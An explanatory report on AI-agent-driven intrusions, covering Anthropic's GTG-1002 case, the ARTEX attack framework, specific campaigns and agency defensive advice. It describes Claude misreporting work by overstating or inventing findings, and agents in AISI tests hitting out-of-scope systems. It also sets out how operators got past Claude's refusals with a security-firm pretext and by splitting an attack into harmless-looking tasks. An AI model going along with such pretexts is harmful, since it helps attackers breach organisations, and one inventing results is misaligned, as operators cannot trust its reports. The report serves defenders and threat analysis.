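An agent that stays within its task is still dangerous if an attacker sets the task. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It traced the operation over ten days, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

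### What GTG-1002 left to the model

The group had built its own agentic attack framework around Claude Code. The framework divided an intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to sub-agents. It tracked the attack's progress and used each result to select the next request. Most of the tools were ordinary security-testing programs that anyone can download.

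Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. Each task also looked harmless by itself, and the model didn't see the wider plan.

| Stage | What Claude did | What humans decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Whether to go on to an actual attack |
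| First access | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested attack code | Whether to use it |
| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and on which sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take |
| Record-keeping | Wrote up every stage | Probably when to pass the access to other teams |

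Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database theft, and a human spent 5 to 20 minutes. Humans account for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, so the overall estimate presumably includes other work, such as choosing targets. It probably leaves out the work of building the framework.

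According to Anthropic, a human approved the attack itself, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. These approvals were a small share of the effort, but if nobody had answered at any one of these points, the intrusion would have stopped there.

Claude also made the operators' work harder by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The problem is worse in a long attack chain, because a false result at one step wastes the steps that build on it.

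### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders had little evidence to check these claims against, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders normally use to search their own networks for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission and thought existing defences would probably detect such ordinary tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than other users do. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, and its report recommends that they use AI.

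The report partly answers Tentler, since Claude misled the attackers too and most of their targets seem not to have been breached. In a 2026 analysis of real attacks, Anthropic gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 and argued that it stood out because the software around the model let the attackers chain stages together. That reasonably answers the point about ordinary tools, but it doesn't supply the missing traces.

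The ARTEX campaigns of 2026 make Anthropic's general account more plausible because several companies have independently examined similar attacks, but this evidence can't confirm the 80% to 90% estimate.

### How ARTEX turns a goal into work for several agents

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub as a free framework for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, reports that a variety of attackers had been using it since at least August. Shivam (2026), in *ARTEX explained*, and the security companies that studied the attacks describe roughly the same process:

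1. The operator types in a target and an objective in ordinary language.
2. A planning agent breaks the objective into smaller tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with existing security tools.
4. The agents add what they find to a shared record.
5. The planner reads the record and sets new tasks, or tries another route if one has failed.

The operator can follow all this on a dashboard and step in at any time.

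At the bus company, one worker agent might find the administrator's password in the forgotten file and add it to the shared record. A second could then try it on the database server while a third was still mapping the network. A lone human intruder would have to do these things one after another. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), says dividing the work among agents probably lets one operator use more techniques against more targets than they could by hand.

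ARTEX is a harness without its own model. The operator connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek or Kimi. The developer therefore doesn't have to pay to train a model, and the framework improves whenever the models do. If a supplier bans an operator, the operator can switch to another supplier. The FBI reports that attackers mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable and fairly cheap and show no visible safeguards if the operator describes the work as penetration testing.

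Some attackers don't pay for the AI models they use. Amazon's decoy systems, which log what intruders do, captured the records of ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the largest campaign stole keys to commercial AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. If a supplier blocks a stolen key, it cuts off the customer it was stolen from, and the attacker moves on to the next key.

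### How far ARTEX has spread

The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied any part in the attacks. By then, people had made copies and modified versions, which remain available. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that in November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial edition. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

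By early November, the security company Check Point had identified 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX console, 1,608 of them exposed to the public internet at the time, according to Shivam. These figures don't measure the number of attackers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) implies that some of the consoles may belong to legitimate testers, and the FBI thinks many more are on private networks where nobody can count them.

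The list of known ARTEX users has grown quickly. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on telecommunications companies, and two groups that Microsoft ties to North Korea. Another is Storm-3358, a financially motivated group that began using ARTEX against the financial sector in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Part of that increase may come from investigators learning what to look for.

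The evidence for some reported cases is much weaker. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* mentions thefts from three US intelligence agencies, but says only that the unidentified attackers "apparently" used ARTEX.

### Hours, minutes and days

The FBI found that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Help Net Security describes a faster case, in which an agent searched GitHub for exposed credentials and within five minutes was taking data from a cloud secrets store. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

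These figures describe the fastest cases, and nobody has published a typical time. The security company Kaspersky studied a separate, slower campaign in which Chinese-speaking operators used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, to attack educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the operators broke in by hand, spent about a day on reconnaissance and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent, gaining control of administrator accounts for the whole network took three to four days. However, the lateral movement, the theft of credentials from several machines and the copying of a database took less than an hour in total. Defenders might have had plenty of time to detect the intrusion before those steps began, but almost no time to interrupt them.

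### The South Korean banks

The FBI reports that attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) names Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks as the targets and reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker had combined ARTEX with Claude Code.

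CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably an individual in China and hasn't confirmed a link to any state, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. If the attacker did act alone, one person reached several large banks' data with tools anyone could get, though that doesn't show how skilled the person was.

iAfrica also describes a separate case, in which South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. The two cases are easy to confuse, but their victims and totals should not be combined.

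### ConnectWise: sign-in attempts and successes

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' IT, so its applications can access many organisations' systems. In October 2026, attackers gained control of the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state.

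Storm-0940 tried two approaches that month. The first was password spraying, in which an attacker tries likely passwords on many accounts. Between 10 and 14 October, the group made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that every attempt failed, almost 98% of them because of account lockouts.

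The second approach used the stolen ConnectWise credentials, which let the attackers sign in as a trusted application without any employee logging in. They attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's area in Microsoft's cloud). In its alert, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to these tenants, but a version of the text published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead, which matches Microsoft's account.

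The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft's summary as saying that the group tried to sign in to those 2,250 tenants 2,900 times a minute. But in Microsoft's detailed figures, 2,900 a minute is the peak rate of the failed password spraying at eight organisations.

The security company Huntress provides the best public count of successes. iAfrica reports that Huntress found at least 162 compromised tenants, and Tom's Hardware dates that count to 16 October. Tom's Hardware also reports that, a day later, Huntress had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300 of them. That is a success rate of about 30% among the tenants Huntress could see. The lower rate of about 7%, from dividing 162 by 2,250, mixes an early count by one company with a later total from another.

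Microsoft points out that a successful sign-in also doesn't prove theft. But in some tenants the attackers changed credentials, groups and administrator roles to keep their access. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had compromised its customers' backups, but it took several services offline while it investigated.

How much the AI contributed is unclear. Reports don't explain how the group stole the application credentials, which the second approach required. The group swept through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress thought looked like "a script working from a target list." An ordinary script could have done that part, although Microsoft attributes the sign-ins to AI agents.

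### Vapor Panda: nine victims or 140?

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second Chinese group, Vapor Panda, apparently unconnected with the ConnectWise attack. The group started using ARTEX on 17 October. Over 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, US defence companies and telecommunications providers, in at least 14 countries.

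Reports differ on whether the group compromised nine of these organisations or 140, but both figures come from CrowdStrike. In its own report, the company confirmed activity after the break-in, such as installing a backdoor, at nine organisations. The figure of 140 reflects its later statement to CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion with moderate confidence, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains. Nine is therefore a minimum, and 140 is an estimate that includes probable cases.

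| Operation | Targets | Confirmed successes | Later or wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | |
| Storm-0940, password spraying | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | None | |
| Storm-0940, ConnectWise credentials | Over 2,250 tenants | 162 tenants by 16 October | Over 300 a day later |
| Vapor Panda | Over 200 organisations | 9 | About 140, including probable cases |

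### What changed between GTG-1002 and ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build its framework, but less than a year later attackers could download one. The FBI concludes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The South Korean case may be an example of this, but most of the groups on Microsoft's list are experienced and would be dangerous without ARTEX. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the activity a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, according to iTnews. That description fits Vapor Panda poorly, since CrowdStrike says the group has spied on governments since 2021. ARTEX clearly makes it easier to start an attack, but there is less evidence about how often unskilled users succeed.

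Humans still direct the work in both cases. GTG-1002's operators approved the main transitions, and transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike show Vapor Panda's operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. The FBI says ARTEX needs minimal human interaction after the operator sets the objective, but this seems to describe the framework's capabilities better than this group's use of it. Nambiar sees no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking.

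The choice of model affects who can notice the attack. GTG-1002 ran on Claude, so Anthropic could watch the whole campaign, and the sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Investigators have had to reconstruct the ARTEX campaigns from victims' networks, decoys and badly secured consoles. Attackers still use closed models, as when Claude Code was combined with ARTEX in South Korea.

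Both operations seem to have been noisy. GTG-1002 sent requests faster than any human could, although Anthropic doesn't describe how visible they were to the victims. ARTEX doesn't try to hide by default, and its rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages stand out in logs. Britain's NCSC expects that later frameworks may be stealthier. Operators can already add some stealth. Vapor Panda's operators, for example, told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's detection software.

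Most of the weaknesses were familiar. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, and the FBI's list includes weak administrator passwords, services with no login check and credentials left in files. At a Greek government organisation, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agent a copy of a mail server's directory from 2022, containing keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes and found remote-access settings in a sent email. It used these settings, together with a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to reach the internal network. Each item was of limited use alone. Agents make it easy to search old stolen data, so a leak that nobody had time to exploit in 2022 may now be worth an attacker's attention.

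### Real intrusions and the test results

GTG-1002 broke into several organisations in 2025, months before any model completed AISI's range, The Last Ones. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the campaign, never finished it. Failures on the range were therefore a poor guide to how soon AI-run intrusions would happen. GTG-1002's operators had advantages that AISI's agent lacked, since they could choose among 30 targets, discard the model's false findings and decide when to continue.

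DeepSeek's popularity is also surprising, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did not reach the data at the end of AISI's range. The number of targets may be part of the explanation. An attacker who tries 200 networks can expect about four successes even if the framework gets through only 2% of them. A range measures how far a model gets in one network, but an espionage group with a long list of targets can abandon the difficult ones.

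Attackers also use much larger token budgets. The planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for a whole attempt. That needn't be expensive, since AISI's full runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 each. If each run used the full 100 million tokens, 1.4 billion would cost about $17 at the same rate. Several models were still improving when their budgets ran out in AISI's tests, so attackers with larger budgets may get further than those tests show.

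The ranges had no active defenders, so their results could not show what defences can do, but the real cases provide some evidence. Account lockouts defeated the password spraying. The FBI also reports that security software on the machines blocked attempts at lateral movement to domain controllers, the servers that manage a network's accounts. This supports ASD's view that existing controls still slow down such attacks. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell these defences, so it isn't neutral.

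The password spraying also shows the limits of persistence. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 151,000 should have succeeded. But the lockouts and the absence of easily guessed passwords affected nearly every attempt in the same way, so the attackers gained nothing from speed. A stolen credential then worked at hundreds of organisations.

Real attackers also face two difficulties that AISI's agents don't. They first have to get into the network, which Storm-0940 did with stolen credentials and the attackers Kaspersky described did by hand. They also have to find out whether the agent's reports are true, which caused trouble for GTG-1002. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon also couldn't verify what the ARTEX agents claimed to have achieved on systems it didn't monitor. Investigators who recover an agent's records therefore can't assume that every victim it lists was actually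 breached.

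## What agencies tell defenders facing agent-driven attacks

In November 2026, three agencies told organisations how to defend themselves against attackers who run agents. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Britain's NCSC published a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November, and CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) on 30 November. Almost all the advice is about the organisation's own network, because a defender can't restrict the permissions of an attacker's agent.

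### Familiar weaknesses, more attempts

The agencies largely agree on what has changed. According to CISA, agentic offensive frameworks let attackers move faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they target. Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September and considers none of the exploited weaknesses new. Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. O Liberal reports in *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* that some of the attacks made services unavailable and others breached systems.

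More attempts of the same kind can be worse than it sounds, especially for small organisations, as Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems explains in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents are cheap enough to use for searching an unimportant company's forgotten web addresses, old interfaces and past versions of its code. A bus company, for example, may have had a neglected test login page for ten years without harm because no skilled attacker ever looked at it.

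The NCSC's annual review for the year to 31 August 2026 supports the claim that the weaknesses are familiar. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives the main figures. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. NCSC head Richard Horne blames years of neglected maintenance, and a press release about the review, *Cyber chief*, uses the phrase "tech on the cheap".

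The review can't confirm the recent rise, because the year it covers ended just before the rise began. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure, but MeriTalk notes that the agency gave no number and named no victims. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running offensive frameworks on 8,105 machines. Some of those probably belong to legitimate testers. The rise seems clear, since several agencies and companies report it independently, but nobody has published a reliable measure of its size.

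The diagnosis may also not last, because better models may find new weaknesses even if today's frameworks exploit old ones. In early December, the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about the newest frontier models.

### Stopping first access

An agent on the internet can't probe a service it can't reach, so the NCSC asks organisations to find out what they expose, restrict as much of it as possible to staff and partners, and harden the rest. According to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), the FBI's alert lists some places that organisations tend to overlook, including supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and old services. Roth goes further and wants organisations to justify keeping every open port, plug-in and supplier connection, an approach he calls "defensive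 minimalism".

For patching, CISA already had a detailed scheme. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, a compulsory order to federal agencies, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on systems that lack it. Agencies set the deadline for each flaw by answering four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises:

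- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

Each of the four questions has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations, matching the security company Tenable's count of tiers. In the most urgent tiers, agencies have three days to fix a flaw. They must also check whether an intruder has already got in, because a patch won't remove one. The least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. Taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. If agents make more attacks automatable, more flaws will move into the urgent tiers without any change to the directive.

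Suppose attackers try a particular flaw on a given system about once every 30 days, at random times. If the agency patches after three days, the chance of an attack before the patch is about 10%, compared with 86% if it patches after 60 days. If agents make the attempts five times as frequent, those chances rise to 39% and nearly 100%. Fast patching still helps a lot, but a considerable risk remains even when the agency meets the shortest deadline.

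The directive also can't help with a weakness that has no patch. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC thinks the frameworks are mostly exploiting default or leaked passwords, badly protected APIs (the interfaces that programs use to talk to each other) and configuration mistakes, rather than known vulnerabilities. A leaked password never enters CISA's catalogue, so no deadline applies to it. CISA's November alert gives patching more prominence. The two agencies can both be right, since the NCSC is describing recent attacks by these frameworks, while CISA's directive covers all attackers. But an organisation worried mainly about ARTEX should probably spend its first week looking for exposed passwords.

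CISA wants organisations to use phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a physical key that responds only to the genuine website. If the clerk at the bus company had used one, a fake login page could not have captured anything the intruder could use to log in. CISA also wants organisations to remove older sign-in methods, because an intruder with a password will look for a system that still accepts a password alone.

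This doesn't protect accounts that software uses, because no person is present to touch a key. The attackers who signed in with ConnectWise's stolen credentials used this kind of account. The FBI tells organisations to know what each of these credentials can access and how to disable it.

The NCSC also recommends rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account may make in a given time. Suppose an agent needs 3,000 requests to work out how to read other customers' bookings through the bus company's app. At 1,500 requests an hour, this takes two hours. A limit of 60 an hour extends it to 50 hours, which gives the company more time to notice. The attacker could cut the time back to two hours by opening 25 accounts, so the NCSC also wants organisations to slow down account creation, particularly with disposable email addresses.

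The NCSC also suggests that organisations show outsiders error messages that reveal nothing useful, because a detailed message helps an agent plan its next action.

### Stopping an intruder who is already inside

Least privilege and segmentation limit what the intruder can do with one compromised account or machine. Segmentation divides a network so that traffic between its parts has to pass a barrier. CISA applies least privilege to machines as well as people, and asks that public-facing devices have access only to the internal resources they need. If the bus company's web server doesn't need to connect to the payroll system, the network should block the connection.

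Decoys work well against attackers who value speed over stealth. The NCSC suggests honeytokens, such as a fake password stored where no legitimate user would look. Anyone who uses it is almost certainly an intruder. Suppose an intruder finds 100 credentials on a network, including five decoys that look like the rest. A careful intruder who tries ten at random has a 42% chance of using at least one decoy, compared with 93% for an agent that tries 40. The NCSC adds that decoys use up an agent's time and keep it away from real systems.

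Ireland's cyber security centre gives similar advice, but contributors to a draft briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warn that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do, Help Net Security reports. An agent that learns to recognise common decoys can avoid them.

Responders need logs to know what to disconnect. CISA asks organisations to copy their logs to a separate, protected system. It also recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Bursts are a good sign of today's agent frameworks, though an attacker could slow the agent down to avoid them. Outgoing traffic is harder to hide because an attacker stealing data has to send it somewhere.

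CISA also wants organisations to name the people who may contain an incident, using actions that managers have approved and staff have tested beforehand. Staff should practise collecting evidence too. Disconnecting a server from the network preserves the contents of its memory, which switching it off would destroy.

### Countershift, and where the agencies differ

The FBI started its own 90-day campaign, Countershift, on the day of CISA's alert. It involves all 55 FBI field offices and runs until early March 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* lists its six steps:

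1. Defend at machine speed: decide who can act in an emergency, and cut off an attacker's access after an account takeover.
2. Secure machine identities: know what the passwords and keys used by software can reach, and how to disable them.
3. Secure trusted software: check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a harmful one.
4. Secure and harness "super intelligence" (SI): restrict the powers of AI tools, have a person approve any important decision, and put the same tools to work in defence.
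5. Verify who gets access, because attackers pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers.
6. Operate through disruption: keep essential services running, and check that systems are safe before restoring them.

"Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI tools. CISA uses the same term for the agents in ARTEX.

The table compares the main points of each agency's advice. An empty cell means the measure isn't one of that agency's main points, though the agency may well recommend it elsewhere.

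| Measure | NCSC, eight-point plan | CISA, November alert | FBI, Countershift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed services | Yes | Yes | |
| Updates | Fix flaws in internet-facing systems | Apply promptly, worst first | Check before installing |
| Rate limits and bot challenges | Yes | | |
| Decoys | Yes | | |
| Segmentation | | Yes | |
| Authority to contain, settled beforehand | | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping services running during an attack | | | Yes |
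| AI for defence | In time | | Yes, with human approval for important decisions |

The NCSC focuses on slowing an outside agent down and making it easier to detect, while CISA and the FBI say more about what happens after it gets in. An organisation that followed only the NCSC's eight points could detect an intruder early and still have nobody authorised to respond.

CISA wants organisations to install updates quickly, but the FBI wants them checked first because it is worried about attackers hiding malicious code in them. An organisation can do both by installing an update on a few machines some hours before the rest, but those hours are risky if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects many more urgent updates as AI finds hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, so organisations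 will probably face this choice more often.

The agencies' powers differ too. The NCSC's post, CISA's alert and Countershift are voluntary. BOD 26-04 binds federal agencies, and contractors only through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has ordered the adoption of matching rules by 7 December 2026.

Much of the advice is older than the frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Winter SHIELD* lists the ten recommendations the FBI published in January 2026, months before ARTEX appeared. Six of the ten actions in CISA's November alert closely match items on the FBI's list, including protecting logs and reducing administrator privileges. The FBI also recommends offline backups, which CISA's alert doesn't mention. Backups matter a great deal if an intruder destroys data, though they can't undo a theft.

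### Three hours overnight

The FBI's figure of under three hours from targeting to privileged access comes from the faster cases, but defenders can use it to test their plans. Suppose an agent starts attacking the bus company at midnight, has an administrator's password by 03:00, and triggers an alert that arrives at 03:05. It needs 50 minutes after getting the password to reach the customer database and copy it, similar to the last steps of the intrusion that Kaspersky studied, so it finishes at 03:50. Staff need five minutes to disconnect the database, so they have until 03:45 to start if they are to interrupt the copying.

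The company keeps its data only if the alert, the wait for someone to read it, the decision and the disconnection together take less than 50 minutes. Roth says an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour".

| Arrangement | Database disconnected | Theft complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on duty until 08:00, then an hour for approval | 09:05 | 03:50 | Over five hours too late |
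| Night analyst, an hour for approval | 04:10 | 03:50 | 20 minutes too late |
| The same, but with an instant alert | 04:05 | 03:50 | 15 minutes too late |
| Night analyst with authority to act, ten minutes to check | 03:20 | 03:50 | In time |
| Automatic disconnection, nobody on duty | 03:06 | 03:50 | In time |
| Decoy raises an alert at 01:00, night analyst, an hour for approval | 02:05 | Prevented | In time |
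| Segmentation costs the agent two more hours, night analyst, an hour for approval | 04:10 | 05:50 | In time |
| Decoy and segmentation, nobody on duty until 08:00 | 09:05 | 05:50 | Over three hours too late |

A faster alert saves little time, because detection takes only five of the 70 minutes between privileged access and disconnection. Authorising staff in advance to disconnect systems saves 50 minutes and requires little more than a meeting and some practice. Decoys and segmentation give a slow organisation more time to respond. None of these measures helps if nobody reads the alert until morning, so a company without night staff has to rely on preventing the break-in, on automatic action, or on another organisation's night staff.

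The times are invented except for the FBI's three hours, and real ones vary widely. The security company Elastic, which sells detection software, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. That would leave defenders even less time.

The responder also has to cut off the access the intruder is using. If the intruder has signed in to a cloud service with a stolen key, someone has to cancel the key, because unplugging a server in the depot won't end that access. The analyst may also need another way to reach colleagues, because the intruder could be reading the company's email. CISA's guidance on BOD 26-04 asks for such a channel within two hours of learning about a serious flaw.

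Advance authority to cut off a system can disrupt service when the alert is false. If the bus company cuts off its database by mistake for an hour a month, always at 3 a.m., few passengers will notice. A hospital or a water company could do serious harm with the same rule.

### Why defenders can't copy the attackers

In September 2026, the NCSC addressed this problem in *One does not simply defend agentically*, which sets out its framework for automating defensive actions, starting with those that carry the least risk to the business. At the bus company, an agent that alerts the night analyst to a suspicious login can do little damage. One that disables a single clerk's account might delay a shift, and one that rewrites the firewall rules might stop ticket sales.

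The NCSC's David Chismon thinks organisational politics hinders defenders' use of agents more than technology does. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server, but a defender who makes the same mistake causes the kind of outage the company pays to avoid. ITPro reports that he compares this with older defensive work. Companies usually test an application before it goes live and report the flaws to its developers. Their monitoring teams copy data from live systems and study it elsewhere. Both arrangements took a lot of preparation and kept risky work away from running services, a separation that is lost when an agent acts on live systems.

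Chismon wants research into ways to prove that an action is safe. Suppose a defensive agent is about to close a network port that seems unused. Thirty days of traffic logs may show no connections, but an old ticket machine might use the port once a quarter. Chismon suggests using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its clients use. AI could also examine a program to identify every network call it could make. For the ticket machine's software, this would show whether it could use the port, even if the machine had not connected all year. With such proof, organisations could let agents close unused services automatically, which would help greatly against attackers who search for them automatically.

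Some practitioners think Chismon makes it sound too easy for attackers. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that attackers also have to control their agents, because an agent that contacts the wrong target or reveals its operator can lead to an arrest. A defender whose agent breaks something faces an outage review. South Korean police have arrested an ARTEX gang, so the risk is real for criminals within their reach. It is much lower for state-backed groups, and ARTEX's noisiness suggests many operators aren't very worried.

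Krell's practical advice is close to the NCSC's. He recommends pre-approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions, with a clear owner for each system and a tested way to undo each action. A person would still have to approve anything with a wide or uncertain effect. Pre-approval would cover isolating the bus company's database at night, but not changing the settings of a water pump.

### Cyber Shield

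On 7 July 2026, the NCSC described a larger plan for automated defence called Cyber Shield. The agency expects attackers to run fully autonomous intrusions soon, and wants a national system in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against attacks as they happen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the system would automatically scan important British networks and block known malicious sites, and agents would share information between organisations. Each organisation would keep control of the agents working on its systems. The NCSC plans to start with government and critical infrastructure and admits that the project "faces significant delivery challenges".

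Cyber Shield could help with the slowest part of the overnight timeline. If one company's agents recognise an attack at 01:00, the attacker's other targets could block it a minute later, even those with nobody on duty. This requires companies to share information that may embarrass them. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ considers trusted sharing the biggest challenge.

The same speed would also spread mistakes. A company that wrongly blocks a payment provider loses its own sales for an hour, but a mistaken automatic national block would affect every participant at once. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the plan but warns in Professional Security that a wrong action in hospitals or industrial plants "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". The red agents would need limits too, since agents in AISI's tests sometimes targeted systems outside their scope.

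Finding weaknesses doesn't fix them, and Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks in the same article what will happen to a national scanner's findings. An organisation that already has 500 unpatched flaws gains little from hearing about 200 more unless someone tells it which to fix first. The NCSC says organisations should get the basics right now rather than wait for agentic defence.

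### Late advice, small utilities and money

Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, welcomed the American advice but thinks it came late. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes him as wanting the fourth company to hear about an attack that the FBI has seen at three others "while there's still time to act". He has a case on timing, since attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and CrowdStrike's count of agent attacks rose steeply in October, but the FBI published its alert only in mid-November. However, much of the advice had been public since January, so an organisation that had followed it would have been reasonably well prepared before the warning came.

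Thomas also describes a worker at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens points out that a rural hospital or utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Such places lack the staff to follow advice like "designate authorised users". Both men want the government to help pay for regional response teams and for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share.

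Sharing makes round-the-clock cover more affordable for small utilities. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. That may be more than a small utility's whole IT department, but ten utilities could split the cost and pay for half a person each. Outside help after a break-in is less dependable, since specialist firms may be too busy to respond during a surge of attacks, according to Legal 500.

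John Strand of Black Hills Information Security defends the government's role by comparing it to a weather station, which tells people what is coming and leaves them to prepare. He adds that organisations may have to answer for what they did after a warning. This works for a large company with money to spend, but a utility that can't afford night staff gets the liability without the means to reduce it.

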